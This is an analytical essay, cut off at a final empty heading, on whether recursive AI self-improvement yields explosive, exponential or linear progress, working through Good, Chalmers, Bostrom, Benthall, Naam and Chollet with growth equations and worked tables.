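# Does each new level of machine intelligence stay equally hard to invent? Models of difficulty and the case for linear progress

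## What "constant difficulty" could mean

Recursive self-improvement is the use of artificial intelligence to help build more capable artificial intelligence. People have argued for sixty years about whether this process would speed up. The answer depends on how much better each machine is at research than the one before it, and on how much harder the next machine is to invent. Progress accelerates if research ability grows faster than difficulty, and slows if difficulty grows faster. If the two rise together, each new level of capability takes about as long to reach as the last, and progress is linear.

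### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

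Good had sketched the same idea three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", but thought this unlikely. An editor's note at the end of the chapter adds that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway on them. The editor was thinking of psychical research, but the note is also a fair statement of the main objection to Good if it is applied to the design of better machines.

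Good's argument establishes only one step, from the first ultraintelligent machine to a better one, but an explosion needs many. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good implicitly assumes the design step can repeat, with one AI creating a second, the second a third, and so on. Even endless repetition would not guarantee an explosion, because each new machine could take longer to design than the last. Good also needs the unstated premise that the difficulty of the next step does not grow faster than the designer's ability.

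The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recast Good's reasoning as a proof by induction in *The Singularity*. The first machine more intelligent than any human exceeds its makers by some amount. If every machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least that amount, enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. This condition rests on the premise that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis, which became the usual name for a premise of this kind.

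Chalmers listed four ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Humans may not yet be at a point where they can build anything cleverer than themselves. Intelligence may be a poor guide to design skill, so that a cleverer system is no better at building systems. Or returns may diminish, with a 10% gain in one generation leading to gains of 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after, so that the total gain always stays below 25%. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious possibility, but replied that Turing had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

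That example is weak support for such a large claim. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that it comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, though many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers. Chalmers had already narrowed the thesis to a limited number of generations, such as a hundred. This makes the claim easier to believe but provides no evidence about the second generation or any later one.

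Two years later, in a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, expressed "a mild disappointment" that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, though the whole case might largely depend on it. He also repeats a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the pupils' brains may limit the process anyway. Designing AI may well differ from teaching in both respects, as Chalmers says a defender of Good could argue, but because this has to be argued, Good cannot claim that an intelligence explosion would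 "unquestionably" follow.

The proportionality thesis is also a claim about what a designer can build, and it leaves open how long that takes. Chalmers's conclusion that superintelligence would arrive soon rests on a separate assumption, that the machines would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Someone could accept the thesis and still hold that every generation will take two years to produce the next.

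The same return per round of improvement can produce very different speeds of growth, as a comparison from nuclear physics shows. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats Good's premise as a question of how much return a machine gets when it invests its intelligence in improving intelligence. It borrows the symbol k from nuclear chain reactions, where k is the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below one. In the first human-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because the growth depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. With the same k and no such delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast.

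### Work, time and research power

"Difficulty" can therefore mean either the work that a step needs or the time that it takes, and much confusion comes from switching between the two meanings. A fishing example from Thorstad, with one addition, separates them. Thorstad asks the reader to imagine fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught live in the shallows and bite at anything. The remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours to days. The addition, which is not Thorstad's, is that the angler sells each fish and spends the money on better tackle.

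Each fish caught stands for a level, which in AI is a step on some chosen scale of capability. The scale always needs to be specified, because the same history can be a straight line on one scale and a steep curve on another. It could measure something narrower than general intelligence. Chalmers notes that programming ability would work, as long as better programmers can create still better ones.

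The difficulty of the next fish is the number of hours a beginner with a plain rod would need to land it. Using the same beginner throughout makes the measure depend on the pond and not on who is fishing. For AI, the unit is an hour of work by a researcher of fixed ability.

The angler's power is the number of hours a beginner would need to do as much fishing as the angler does in one hour with the present tackle. Similarly, the research power of a generation of AI is the amount of research it does in a year with its human colleagues and computers, measured in units of work by a researcher of fixed ability.

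Relative difficulty is how hard a step is for whoever is taking it. It is measured as the time the step takes, which equals the work required divided by the power available. As Thorstad recounts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the difficulty "recalcitrance" and the effort "optimization power", and has intelligence rising at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

### Constant work and constant time

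"Each level stays equally hard to invent" can mean three different things. Suppose the first fish takes eight beginner-hours to catch and, where the tackle improves, each sale pays for tackle twice as powerful.

| What stays constant | Work for each of four fish (beginner-hours) | Angler's power | Hours until each catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, with an angler who never improves | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
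| Work, with an angler who improves | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| Time | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |

If each advance takes the same amount of work and the inventor never improves, progress is linear. A fixed team of human researchers facing equally hard problems would produce advances at a steady pace. The assumption of a fixed inventor has some historical basis. Yudkowsky observes that people invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to use the gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, did not consider the AI research of the day self-improvement, because the scientists who wrote the ever better software "remain unenhanced".

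The assumption of constant work fits the historical evidence less well. Thorstad cites drug development, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In a field like that, a fixed team's progress slows over time rather than staying linear.

The assumption of a fixed inventor stops being strictly true once AI does part of the research, because the inventor then changes with every generation. AI already does some of this work. Ord lists systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, wrote code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI companies now report that AI speeds up their internal research. The size of the effect is a separate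 question. A fixed team is still a decent approximation while AI does only a small share of the work, but it gets worse as that share grows.

If each level takes the same amount of work but the inventors keep improving, progress accelerates sharply. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985, and Ord retells it. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research behind the doublings. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord does not expect this to happen, because the industry has needed more and more labour and capital to sustain the doublings, and because physics sets limits. The explosion follows from assuming that every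 doubling takes the same amount of work. Anyone who says that each level of AI will be equally hard to invent, and means that it will take equal work, is assuming something close to Solomonoff's model.

Constant time is a different claim, and it is the one mainly at issue when someone predicts that AI will keep improving AI but progress will stay linear. On this view, each generation is better at research than the last, but the next step is harder by the same factor, so the time between generations stays the same. This is compatible with recursive self-improvement. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner.

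Part of the case for constant time is strong. Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder because of the problems themselves, not the agents working on them, so better researchers still face rising difficulty. Tadepalli, who considers self-sustaining acceleration a real possibility, agrees that each further improvement in AI needs more research effort than the last, partly because the field has used up some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

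For the time per level to stay constant, difficulty must also rise at the right rate. If each fish takes only 1.5 times as much work as the one before, while the tackle still doubles in power, the waits are 8 hours, 6 hours and 4.5 hours. Progress accelerates even though every fish is harder to catch than the last. If the work triples each time, the waits are 8, 12 and 18 hours, so progress slows even though the angler keeps getting better. The wait stays at eight hours only if the work per fish and the power of the tackle grow by the same factor every time. It is hard to see why they should, since the work depends on the problem and the tackle on the researcher. Where each level is a doubling of capability, constant time per level is exponential growth, which Ord says economists call a "knife-edge solution" because an exact match looks so unlikely. A rough match over a limited period is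 much easier to believe than an exact and permanent one.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this balance as a ratio: how strongly AI helps AI research, divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is above one and fade if it is below one. If the ratio is exactly one and everything else is held fixed, progress on Burtsev's scale of capability keeps a constant speed. Burtsev warns against inferring the ratio from the pace of progress, because a large enough research effort can produce fast progress while the ratio is below one, and a process that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

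A straight line is just as ambiguous. The top and bottom rows of the table have identical waits, although the tackle makes no difference in the top row and accounts for almost all of the angler's speed in the bottom one. The difference would appear only if someone took the tackle away. If that happened before the fourth fish, the top angler would still wait eight hours, but the bottom one would wait 64. In real AI research, companies also keep hiring researchers and buying chips for reasons that have little to do with how good their AI is at research, and these outside inputs can by themselves keep a line straight or bend it upwards.

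The relevant evidence is therefore a record of the people, chips and money that went into AI research, along with a record of the capability that resulted. It must also include measurements, over several generations, of how much each AI contributed to making the next.

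## The growth that follows from each assumption about difficulty

Forecasting how long each step will take requires assumptions about how difficulty and research power change as AI becomes more capable. Forecasts usually assume that each is proportional to a power of capability, in which case a single number determines the shape of the growth curve.

### The growth equation

Let *I* be the level that AI has reached on some chosen scale. Suppose that research power grows in proportion to *I*^a, and the difficulty of the next level in proportion to *I*^b. With a = 1, an AI twice as capable does twice as much research. With a = 0, its capability makes no difference to research at all. With b = 1, the next level takes twice as much work from level 20 as from level 10, and with b = 0 every level takes the same work. Progress per year is research power divided by difficulty:

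rate of progress = k × *I*^(a − b) = k × *I*^p

The constant k sets the speed of growth and represents everything outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers and chips. The shape of the curve depends only on the growth exponent p, which equals a − b. For example, if research power grows as the cube of capability and difficulty grows as the square, the curve is the same as when research power is proportional to capability and difficulty is constant.

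Ord uses this equation, writing r for p, to classify kinds of growth. For any p other than 1, the solution is *I*^(1 − p) = *I*₀^(1 − p) + (1 − p)kt, where *I*₀ is the starting level and t is time. For p = 1, it is *I* = *I*₀e^(kt). Every case in the table starts at level 1 with an initial speed of one level a year.

| p | Level after t years | Years to level 10 | Years to level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
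| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 49.5 | about 5,000 |
| 0 | 1 + t | 9 | 99 |
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 4.3 | 18 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.9 | 0.99 |

If p is below zero, difficulty grows faster than research power, and each level takes longer than the last. The curve flattens but has no ceiling, so AI would still reach level 100 eventually. If p is zero, the curve is a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, the curve bends upwards because each level takes less time than the last, but each doubling of capability still takes longer than the one before.

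At p = 1 every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential, but it need not be fast. A post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account paying 1% interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Whether exponential growth in AI would feel like an explosion depends on k.

When p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation predicts infinite capability at a finite date. With p = 2 and the starting values in the table, that date is exactly one year away. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. The equation would stop fitting before then, much as an exponential stops fitting a population that is running out of food, but it could still describe a large part of the growth.

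The power law is an assumption, and some possible growth curves don't fit it for any value of p. Ord considers a case in which each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers. The rate of progress is then proportional to *I* × log *I*, and growth is doubly exponential, so it eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

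### Five ways to get from level 1 to level 5

A table of whole steps makes the arithmetic easier to check. Step n starts at level n, and one unit of work is the amount a research power of 1 completes in a year.

| Work for step n | Research power during step n | Years for each of the four steps | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 1 | n | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 2.08 |
| n | n | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
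| 2^(n − 1) | n | 1, 1, 1.33, 2 | 5.33 |
| 1 | 2^(n − 1) | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.875 |

Growth is linear in two of these cases. It is linear when a and b are both 0, because a fixed team faces a fixed problem, and when both are 1, because work and power rise together.

The two cases require very different amounts of research. The fixed team needs 4 units of work to reach level 5 and another 4 to reach level 9. When the work rises with the level, the same two stretches take 10 units and then 26. Total work then grows roughly as the square of the level reached, so capability grows roughly as the square root of total research. Anyone who predicts linear progress from AI that does improve at research is predicting roughly this square-root relationship.

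If each step takes 1 unit of work and an AI at level n has power n, progress is exponential. AI reaches level 10 after 2.8 years, level 100 after 5.2 and level 1,000 after 7.5, so each tenfold gain takes about 2.3 years. The early steps are somewhat slower than in the equation with p = 1, because in the table an improvement helps only once the whole step is complete.

If research power doubles at each step while the work stays the same, the first four steps take 1.875 years and all the later ones together take at most another eighth of a year, however many there are. This is Solomonoff's model again, with each level defined as a doubling of research power.

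If the work doubles at each step while power rises only by one, progress slows sharply. The fifth step takes 3.2 years, the tenth takes 51 and the twentieth takes about 26,000. The AI still reaches every level eventually, so it has no strict ceiling, but the later steps take so long that this makes little practical difference.

In both this case and the linear one with work n, every level is harder than the last and every AI is better at research than its predecessor. The only difference is that difficulty rises by a fixed multiple here and by a fixed amount in the linear case.

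### Bostrom's recalcitrance and Benthall's straight line

Bostrom's equation, optimization power divided by recalcitrance, has the same structure. He splits optimization power into effort from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At what he calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. Well before the crossover, the system's gains barely affect the total research effort, so a is close to 0 and progress depends on outside inputs. Well after it, doubling the system's capability roughly doubles the total, so a is close to 1. If recalcitrance is constant from then on, growth is exponential.

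Bostrom thought constant recalcitrance was a special case, and also worked through a case in which it falls. In this example, a roughly constant outside effort has been doubling a system's capability every 18 months. The same effort produces ever larger absolute gains, so recalcitrance is falling in inverse proportion to capability. If it keeps falling this way after the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and the capability curve becomes vertical after 18 months. This case has a = 1 and b = −1 in the growth equation, so p approaches 2 as the system comes to do nearly all the work of improving itself.

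This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that effort was constant. Bostrom took the 18-month doubling from the history of computer chips and software, but the chip industry's effort was growing during that time. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, the same record would imply that recalcitrance had not fallen, and growth after the crossover would be exponential. Bostrom offered the calculation only as an illustration, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the record of past effort.

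Bostrom also gave more concrete reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. A machine that could read with human understanding but at computer speed could absorb a great library within weeks. Its owners could buy it more hardware. Or a single missing insight might have been holding back everything else. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, replied that developers would probably have used up the easy gains from reading and hardware on the way to human level, since neither seems to need a human-level AI. The commenter was right about reading, because developers now train language models on enormous amounts of web text from the start. The commenter also pointed out that such gains happen only once. They move AI further up the curve but do not change p, so they are little evidence of whether later levels will come faster or slower.

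Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, derived linear growth from Bostrom's equation. Benthall assumed that optimization power consists of a fixed outside contribution plus a part proportional to the system's intelligence. With constant recalcitrance, this gives exponential growth. Benthall then assumed that recalcitrance also has a fixed part and a part proportional to intelligence. As intelligence rises, the fixed parts matter less, and the rate of progress approaches a constant.

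Suppose, as an invented example, that human researchers supply 10 units of work a year, that the AI adds one unit for each level it has reached, and that the next level takes 20 units plus half a unit for each level already reached. Progress starts at half a level a year. It reaches 1.6 levels a year at level 100 and 1.9 at level 1,000, and never exceeds 2. By level 1,000 the AI is doing 99% of the research, and progress is close to linear but about four times as fast as when humans did all the work. A forecast of linear progress is compatible with a large earlier speed-up. With other numbers the rate would fall toward its final value instead, although Benthall describes it only as approaching "from below".

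Benthall also writes, mistakenly, that Bostrom did not mention that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. Bostrom noted that developers often make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder, and argued that growth could still be fast if optimization power rose quickly enough to compensate. Both accept that b may be positive, but they disagree about how large it is compared with a.

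Besides the familiar point that the easiest improvements go first, Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise because there are limits on how a system can improve its predictions, and better prediction is part of becoming more intelligent in any domain. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve the assumptions it starts from without learning from data. It can get better data only by interacting with the world, which is harder in some surroundings than in others.

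If this is right, a system that could only rewrite its own code would eventually stop improving rather than keep improving at a constant rate. For hardware and data, Benthall says only that recalcitrance would rise if they became more costly to find, and nothing in the analysis makes it rise in proportion to intelligence. The model shows that linear growth is consistent with Bostrom's equation, so the equation does not guarantee an explosion. But the model gives no reason to think linear growth is likely, and Benthall does not call the argument decisive.

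### How much harder each doubling has to be

Many measures of AI progress count doublings, so it helps to restate these conditions in doublings. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay from the web forum LessWrong, does this for exponential growth. In its model, all possible improvements to an AI's software are ranked by benefit per unit of work, then grouped into tiers that each double the software's quality. If research power is proportional to quality, the time per doubling stays constant only if each tier takes twice as much work as the one before. Growth is slower than exponential if the work more than doubles from tier to tier, and faster if it less than doubles.

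On the same assumption, progress is linear only if each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, because it covers twice as many levels and each level is twice as hard. For example, if step n takes n units of work, going from level 4 to level 8 takes 22 units and going from level 8 to level 16 takes 92.

This leaves a wide range of growth rates between exponential and linear. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, levels still arrive faster and faster, though each doubling takes longer than the one before. A finding that research effort must triple for every doubling would be strong evidence against an explosion at fixed outside inputs, but also evidence against linear progress.

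The essay also estimates how fast software quality would grow in the exponential case. It supposes that an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined arrives in 2080, after 80 years of research. Working at their pace, the AI adds one year's worth of research each year to the existing 80 years' worth. Software quality would then grow by about 1.3% a year and take more than half a century to double. If the AI arrived after 30 years of research instead, quality would double in about 21 years.

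The estimate counts every past year as equally productive, so it is too pessimistic if progress was already speeding up. If the last few years had contributed most of the stock, the AI would start by adding a much larger share each year. The estimate also takes hardware as fixed, although in the essay's own model doubling the hardware would double the speed of improvement. Still, the calculation shows that an AI with the combined ability of the world's researchers would, at first, only match the pace those researchers had already achieved.

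### Whether anything would keep difficulty and research power in balance

Exactly linear progress needs a and b to be equal, the same balance that kept the improving angler's waits constant.

Economists' version of the growth equation shows how odd this requirement is. As Ord explains, it comes from a model by the economist Charles Jones and has two exponents. The exponent λ measures how much faster ideas arrive when more researchers work at once. It is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and *I* measures how efficiently it uses them, then p = 1 + λ − β. Progress is linear only if β equals 1 + λ. But λ depends on how well researchers work in parallel, while β depends on how many good ideas remain and how hard they are to reach, and no known mechanism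 links the two.

Growth is still roughly linear over a moderate range if p is close to 0. With p = 0.1, progress is 26% faster after a tenfold rise in capability and twice as fast after a thousandfold rise. With p = −0.1, it is about 21% slower after a tenfold rise and half as fast after a thousandfold rise. Given noisy measurements over a tenfold range, most people would call either curve a straight line. The curve changes gradually as p crosses 0, whereas raising p even slightly above 1 gives it a vertical asymptote.

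Even rough linearity needs a and b to stay close together, and there are reasons to expect both to change. Difficulty need not rise steadily. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain. Research power can stall for reasons unrelated to the problem. *Why AI may not foom* describes a programmer who spends 5% of the working day looking through code, so a tool that made this instantaneous would speed up the programmer by only about 5%. Likewise, if AI greatly accelerates some parts of research and leaves others at human speed, further gains in capability add little research power, and a falls towards 0. Such a bottleneck makes an explosion less likely, but progress is linear only if successive levels also take the same amount of work, and it slows if they get harder.

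The choice of scale can also create a straight line. Ord's example is chess. A player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of their strength, where strength is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore roughly exponentially in strength, and both descriptions are equally correct.

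A change of scale can also make growth linear for any p below 1. If p is ½, capability grows as the square of time, so its square root grows linearly. In general, *I*^(1 − p) is linear in time. A prediction of linear progress is therefore meaningful only if the scale is fixed in advance, and it matters only if that scale measures something people care about, such as the economic value of the work that AI can do. A vertical asymptote is less sensitive to the choice of scale. Ord shows that if a quantity grows without limit before some date, so does its logarithm. People who disagree about whether progress will be linear or exponential may therefore be using different scales, but this is less likely to explain a disagreement about whether the curve becomes vertical.

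Some forces outside the equation could keep progress linear. Ord lists a limit on monthly capability gains as one possible restriction on recursive self-improvement. If regulators enforced such a limit, progress would be linear on the regulated scale for as long as AI would otherwise have improved faster. A minimum time between generations would have the same effect if each generation brought the same gain. Companies might also steady progress by spending more when it slowed and less when it outpaced what they could sell. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) allows for such influences by making the rate of progress depend on computing power, data, energy, capital and policy as well as on capability.

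*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* also lets those resources depend on capability, so more capable AI can attract or produce more of them.

*CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes by Qin, Khan and Liu on a Harvard course in AI safety, covers a simple case of this second loop. Progress depends on both intelligence and computing power, and the computing power added each year is proportional to intelligence raised to the power c. Growth is exponential if c is 1 and becomes infinite at a finite date if c is larger. Qin, Khan and Liu say that recursive self-improvement "fizzles" if c is below 1, but the word is misleading because capability in this model still grows faster than linearly. Even if c is 0, so that computing power rises by the same amount each year however good the AI is, capability grows as the cube of time when intelligence and computing power carry equal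 weight.

The growth equation gives a straight line at p = 0 only if k is constant. If k is rising because companies are hiring researchers and buying chips, p = 0 gives a curve that bends upwards, and a straight line means p is below zero. With p = −1, for example, holding a steady pace from level 1 to level 100 takes a hundredfold increase in these outside inputs. If they stopped growing at level 100, each further level would take longer than the last. A linear record from a period of rapidly growing investment would therefore be evidence that difficulty was growing faster than AI's research power, and that progress would slow once investment levelled off.

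## Naam's and Chollet's models of slowing or linear growth

Two critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion used simple models to work out how rising difficulty would affect a self-improving AI. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras deep-learning library, concluded in 2012 that the AI would stagnate unless its resources grew exponentially, in which case its progress could be linear. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, concluded in 2014 that it would soon reach a ceiling. Each conclusion depends on a questionable assumption about how difficulty adds up, and changing that assumption makes both models produce linear growth.

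### Naam's ceiling

Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, disputes the writer Vernor Vinge's prediction that each AI would create a more intelligent one "on a still-shorter time scale". He argues that interesting problems usually get harder much faster than they get bigger. For example, computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since chemists first used computers in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Exact simulation is infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximations take work proportional to the square of the size of the problem. Naam then asks what would happen if designing a mind of intelligence *I* likewise took *I*² units of work.

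Suppose a human team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2. Building that AI took 4 units of work, so a mind of intelligence 1 does 4 units per generation. Intelligence here means ability to do AI research, so the new AI does 8 units in the same time, enough to build a successor of intelligence √8, or 2.83. In general, an AI of intelligence *I* builds a successor of intelligence 2√*I*, which gives 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching a ceiling of 4. Naam reports the first gains as 40% and 19%, and says that the AI's intelligence levels off at double its starting value.

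In an earlier version of the essay, on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, the AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure probably comes from taking the square root of 2, which is 1.41, or about 70% of 2. That calculation assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can build only another mind of intelligence 1, even though the team has just built one of intelligence 2. Naam later replaced the 70% with the 40% gain.

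### Paying only for the improvement

In the corrected model, each generation still designs its successor from scratch. Researchers normally start from the existing design and do only the work needed to improve it. Naam does not calculate this case, but it needs only a small change to his model. Going from intelligence 1 to intelligence 2 now takes 4 − 1 = 3 units of work, so a mind of intelligence *I* does 3*I* units per generation, and its successor has an intelligence of √(*I*² + 3*I*).

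| What each generation pays for | Team | First AI | Second AI | Third AI | Fourth AI | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole successor | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | Approach a ceiling of 4 |
| Only the improvement | 1 | 2 | 3.16 | 4.41 | 5.72 | Gain almost 1.5 each |

The same quadratic difficulty now produces nearly linear growth, because research power and the difficulty of reaching one more level both rise in proportion to intelligence. In the growth equation, a and b are both 1, so p is 0.

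Other difficulty curves change in the same way. If total difficulty rises as *I* to the power c, then p = 2 − c. A cubic curve gives p = −1, so progress keeps slowing but never reaches a ceiling. A curve of *I*^1.5 gives p = ½, so each level arrives sooner than the last, whereas Naam's method would give a ceiling of 8. Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty rises linearly or very nearly so. That is right if "takeoff" means at least exponential growth, but a steeper rise in difficulty does not necessarily halt progress.

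In practice, some of the work does have to be repeated. AI companies train many of their large models from scratch, and each training run needs its own computing power. But the companies keep what they learned about how to train models, and Naam's argument is about how hard it is to design them.

### Which replies hit Naam's model

The novelist William Hertling agreed with Naam that AI would not race ahead within days or weeks, and gave the time needed for testing as a further reason. Suppose the first AI needs 10,000 computers to run and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes ten hours of training and two hours of testing, and there are no spare computers for running trials in parallel, a round of improvements takes 1.4 years.

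Hertling still expected a slower takeoff, because once one such AI exists, people can run many copies of it. If computing power keeps doubling every 18 months, the same AI will need only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. This also weakens the point about testing, because after ten years the original 10,000 computers could run 100 trials at once and finish the round in five days.

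Copies matter a great deal in Naam's model. The ceiling equals the number of units of work that a mind of intelligence 1 does in a generation, which is 4, so 10,000 copies that divided the work perfectly would raise it to 40,000. But in Hertling's account the copies come from better chips, which he assumes will keep improving. The chips are an outside input that raises k but leaves p unchanged.

The most thorough reply is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen. Its main objection is that Naam holds resources fixed. One can read Naam's curve the other way round, as a steep rise in the computation needed for each doubling of intelligence. An AI that can get more computation then need not converge on a ceiling.

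This reply works even if the AI gets only more time. Suppose each AI still has to do all the work of inventing its successor, but works for as long as it takes to double its own intelligence. If the human team took a year to build the first AI, the following doublings take two, four and eight years. AI reaches level 2 after one year, level 4 after three, level 8 after seven and level 16 after fifteen, so its intelligence grows linearly. Naam's ceiling appears only when every AI has to do all the work and also finish within the same fixed period.

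More computation would help further, but with diminishing returns. Gwern suggests that resources might grow by thousands or millions of times. If the work required grows with the square of intelligence, a million times as much work yields a thousand times as much intelligence. That is still an enormous gain, but it depends on having enough computers.

Gwern also found Naam's 70% figure senseless, because an AI could always make a successor 100% as intelligent as itself by copying itself. The objection also applies to the corrected model, in which an AI above the ceiling still builds a successor less intelligent than itself. For example, an AI of intelligence 9 would build one of intelligence 6. Copying is also the best reason to count only the difficulty of the improvement in each generation, since the existing design can be reused with almost no effort.

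The point about constant factors is correct but changes less. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science from which Naam borrows, describes how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger, and ignores how large they are to begin with. Gwern notes that better code and specialised hardware can cut them by orders of magnitude. A tenfold saving would raise Naam's ceiling from 4 to 40. If each generation needs resources only for the improvement, the same saving would eventually raise the gain per generation from 1.5 levels to 15. But a single saving of any size would not change the shape of the curve.

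Gwern argues that many problems that are hopeless in the worst case are manageable in practice, especially when a nearly perfect answer will do. In the travelling salesman problem, the work of finding the exact shortest route through a set of cities can rise exponentially with the number of cities. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. This counts against a follow-up post in which Naam cited this problem and said that the difficulty of raising intelligence might well be exponential. It does little to weaken the quadratic model, because Naam took the square from approximate methods. That model's weakness is its analogy with chemistry, where the quantity being squared is the size of a molecule. Naam gives no reason why intelligence should affect the difficulty of design in the same way.

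Finally, Gwern argues that small advantages can have large effects. Based on their ratings, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches. So an AI that stops improving could still transform the world, and the ceiling in Naam's own example is four times the combined intelligence of the team that built the first AI. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that AI will not matter much, but Naam was arguing about the pace of improvement, which does not depend on how large the consequences are.

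### Chollet's pool of discoveries

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) wrote that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century. Yet in his view, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He attributed this to research within a field getting exponentially harder, because early researchers make the big discoveries that need little effort.

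To test the idea, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random impact between 0 and 100 and required a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Each researcher in turn had 100 points of effort and used them on the remaining discoveries that gave the greatest total impact. Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed an average of 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

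The three numbers do not fit what Chollet called an exponential decrease. In an exponential decrease, each figure is the same fraction of the one before, but the second figure is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. If the third had also been 39% of the second, the third researcher would have contributed only 120 points.

The totals come much closer to growing as the square root of the number of researchers. After one, two and three researchers, total impact is 801, 1,111 and 1,357, while exact square-root growth would give 801, 1,133 and 1,387. Chollet does not mention this pattern, but it follows from how he set up the pool. If researchers lower their standards and accept discoveries with half as much impact per point of effort, about twice as many discoveries qualify, with the same average impact but twice the average effort. Doubling the total impact therefore takes about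 four times the total effort.

By the same reasoning, the pattern should end once researchers have collected about two-thirds of the pool's impact, which takes about a third of the total effort. After that, returns fall faster, and the pool runs out after about 50 researchers. Chollet is right that having a million discoveries instead of a hundred would change only the scale of the graph, but the scale determines how long the early pattern lasts. With a million discoveries, it would last for more than 160,000 researchers.

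Naam's model, in which difficulty grows quadratically, also produces square-root returns. So if a self-improving AI drew on Chollet's simulated pool, and its research power were proportional to the impact it had accumulated, its progress on fixed hardware would be roughly linear until about two-thirds of the pool's impact was used up. This result is much more favourable than Chollet's.

### How Chollet's self-improving AI stagnates

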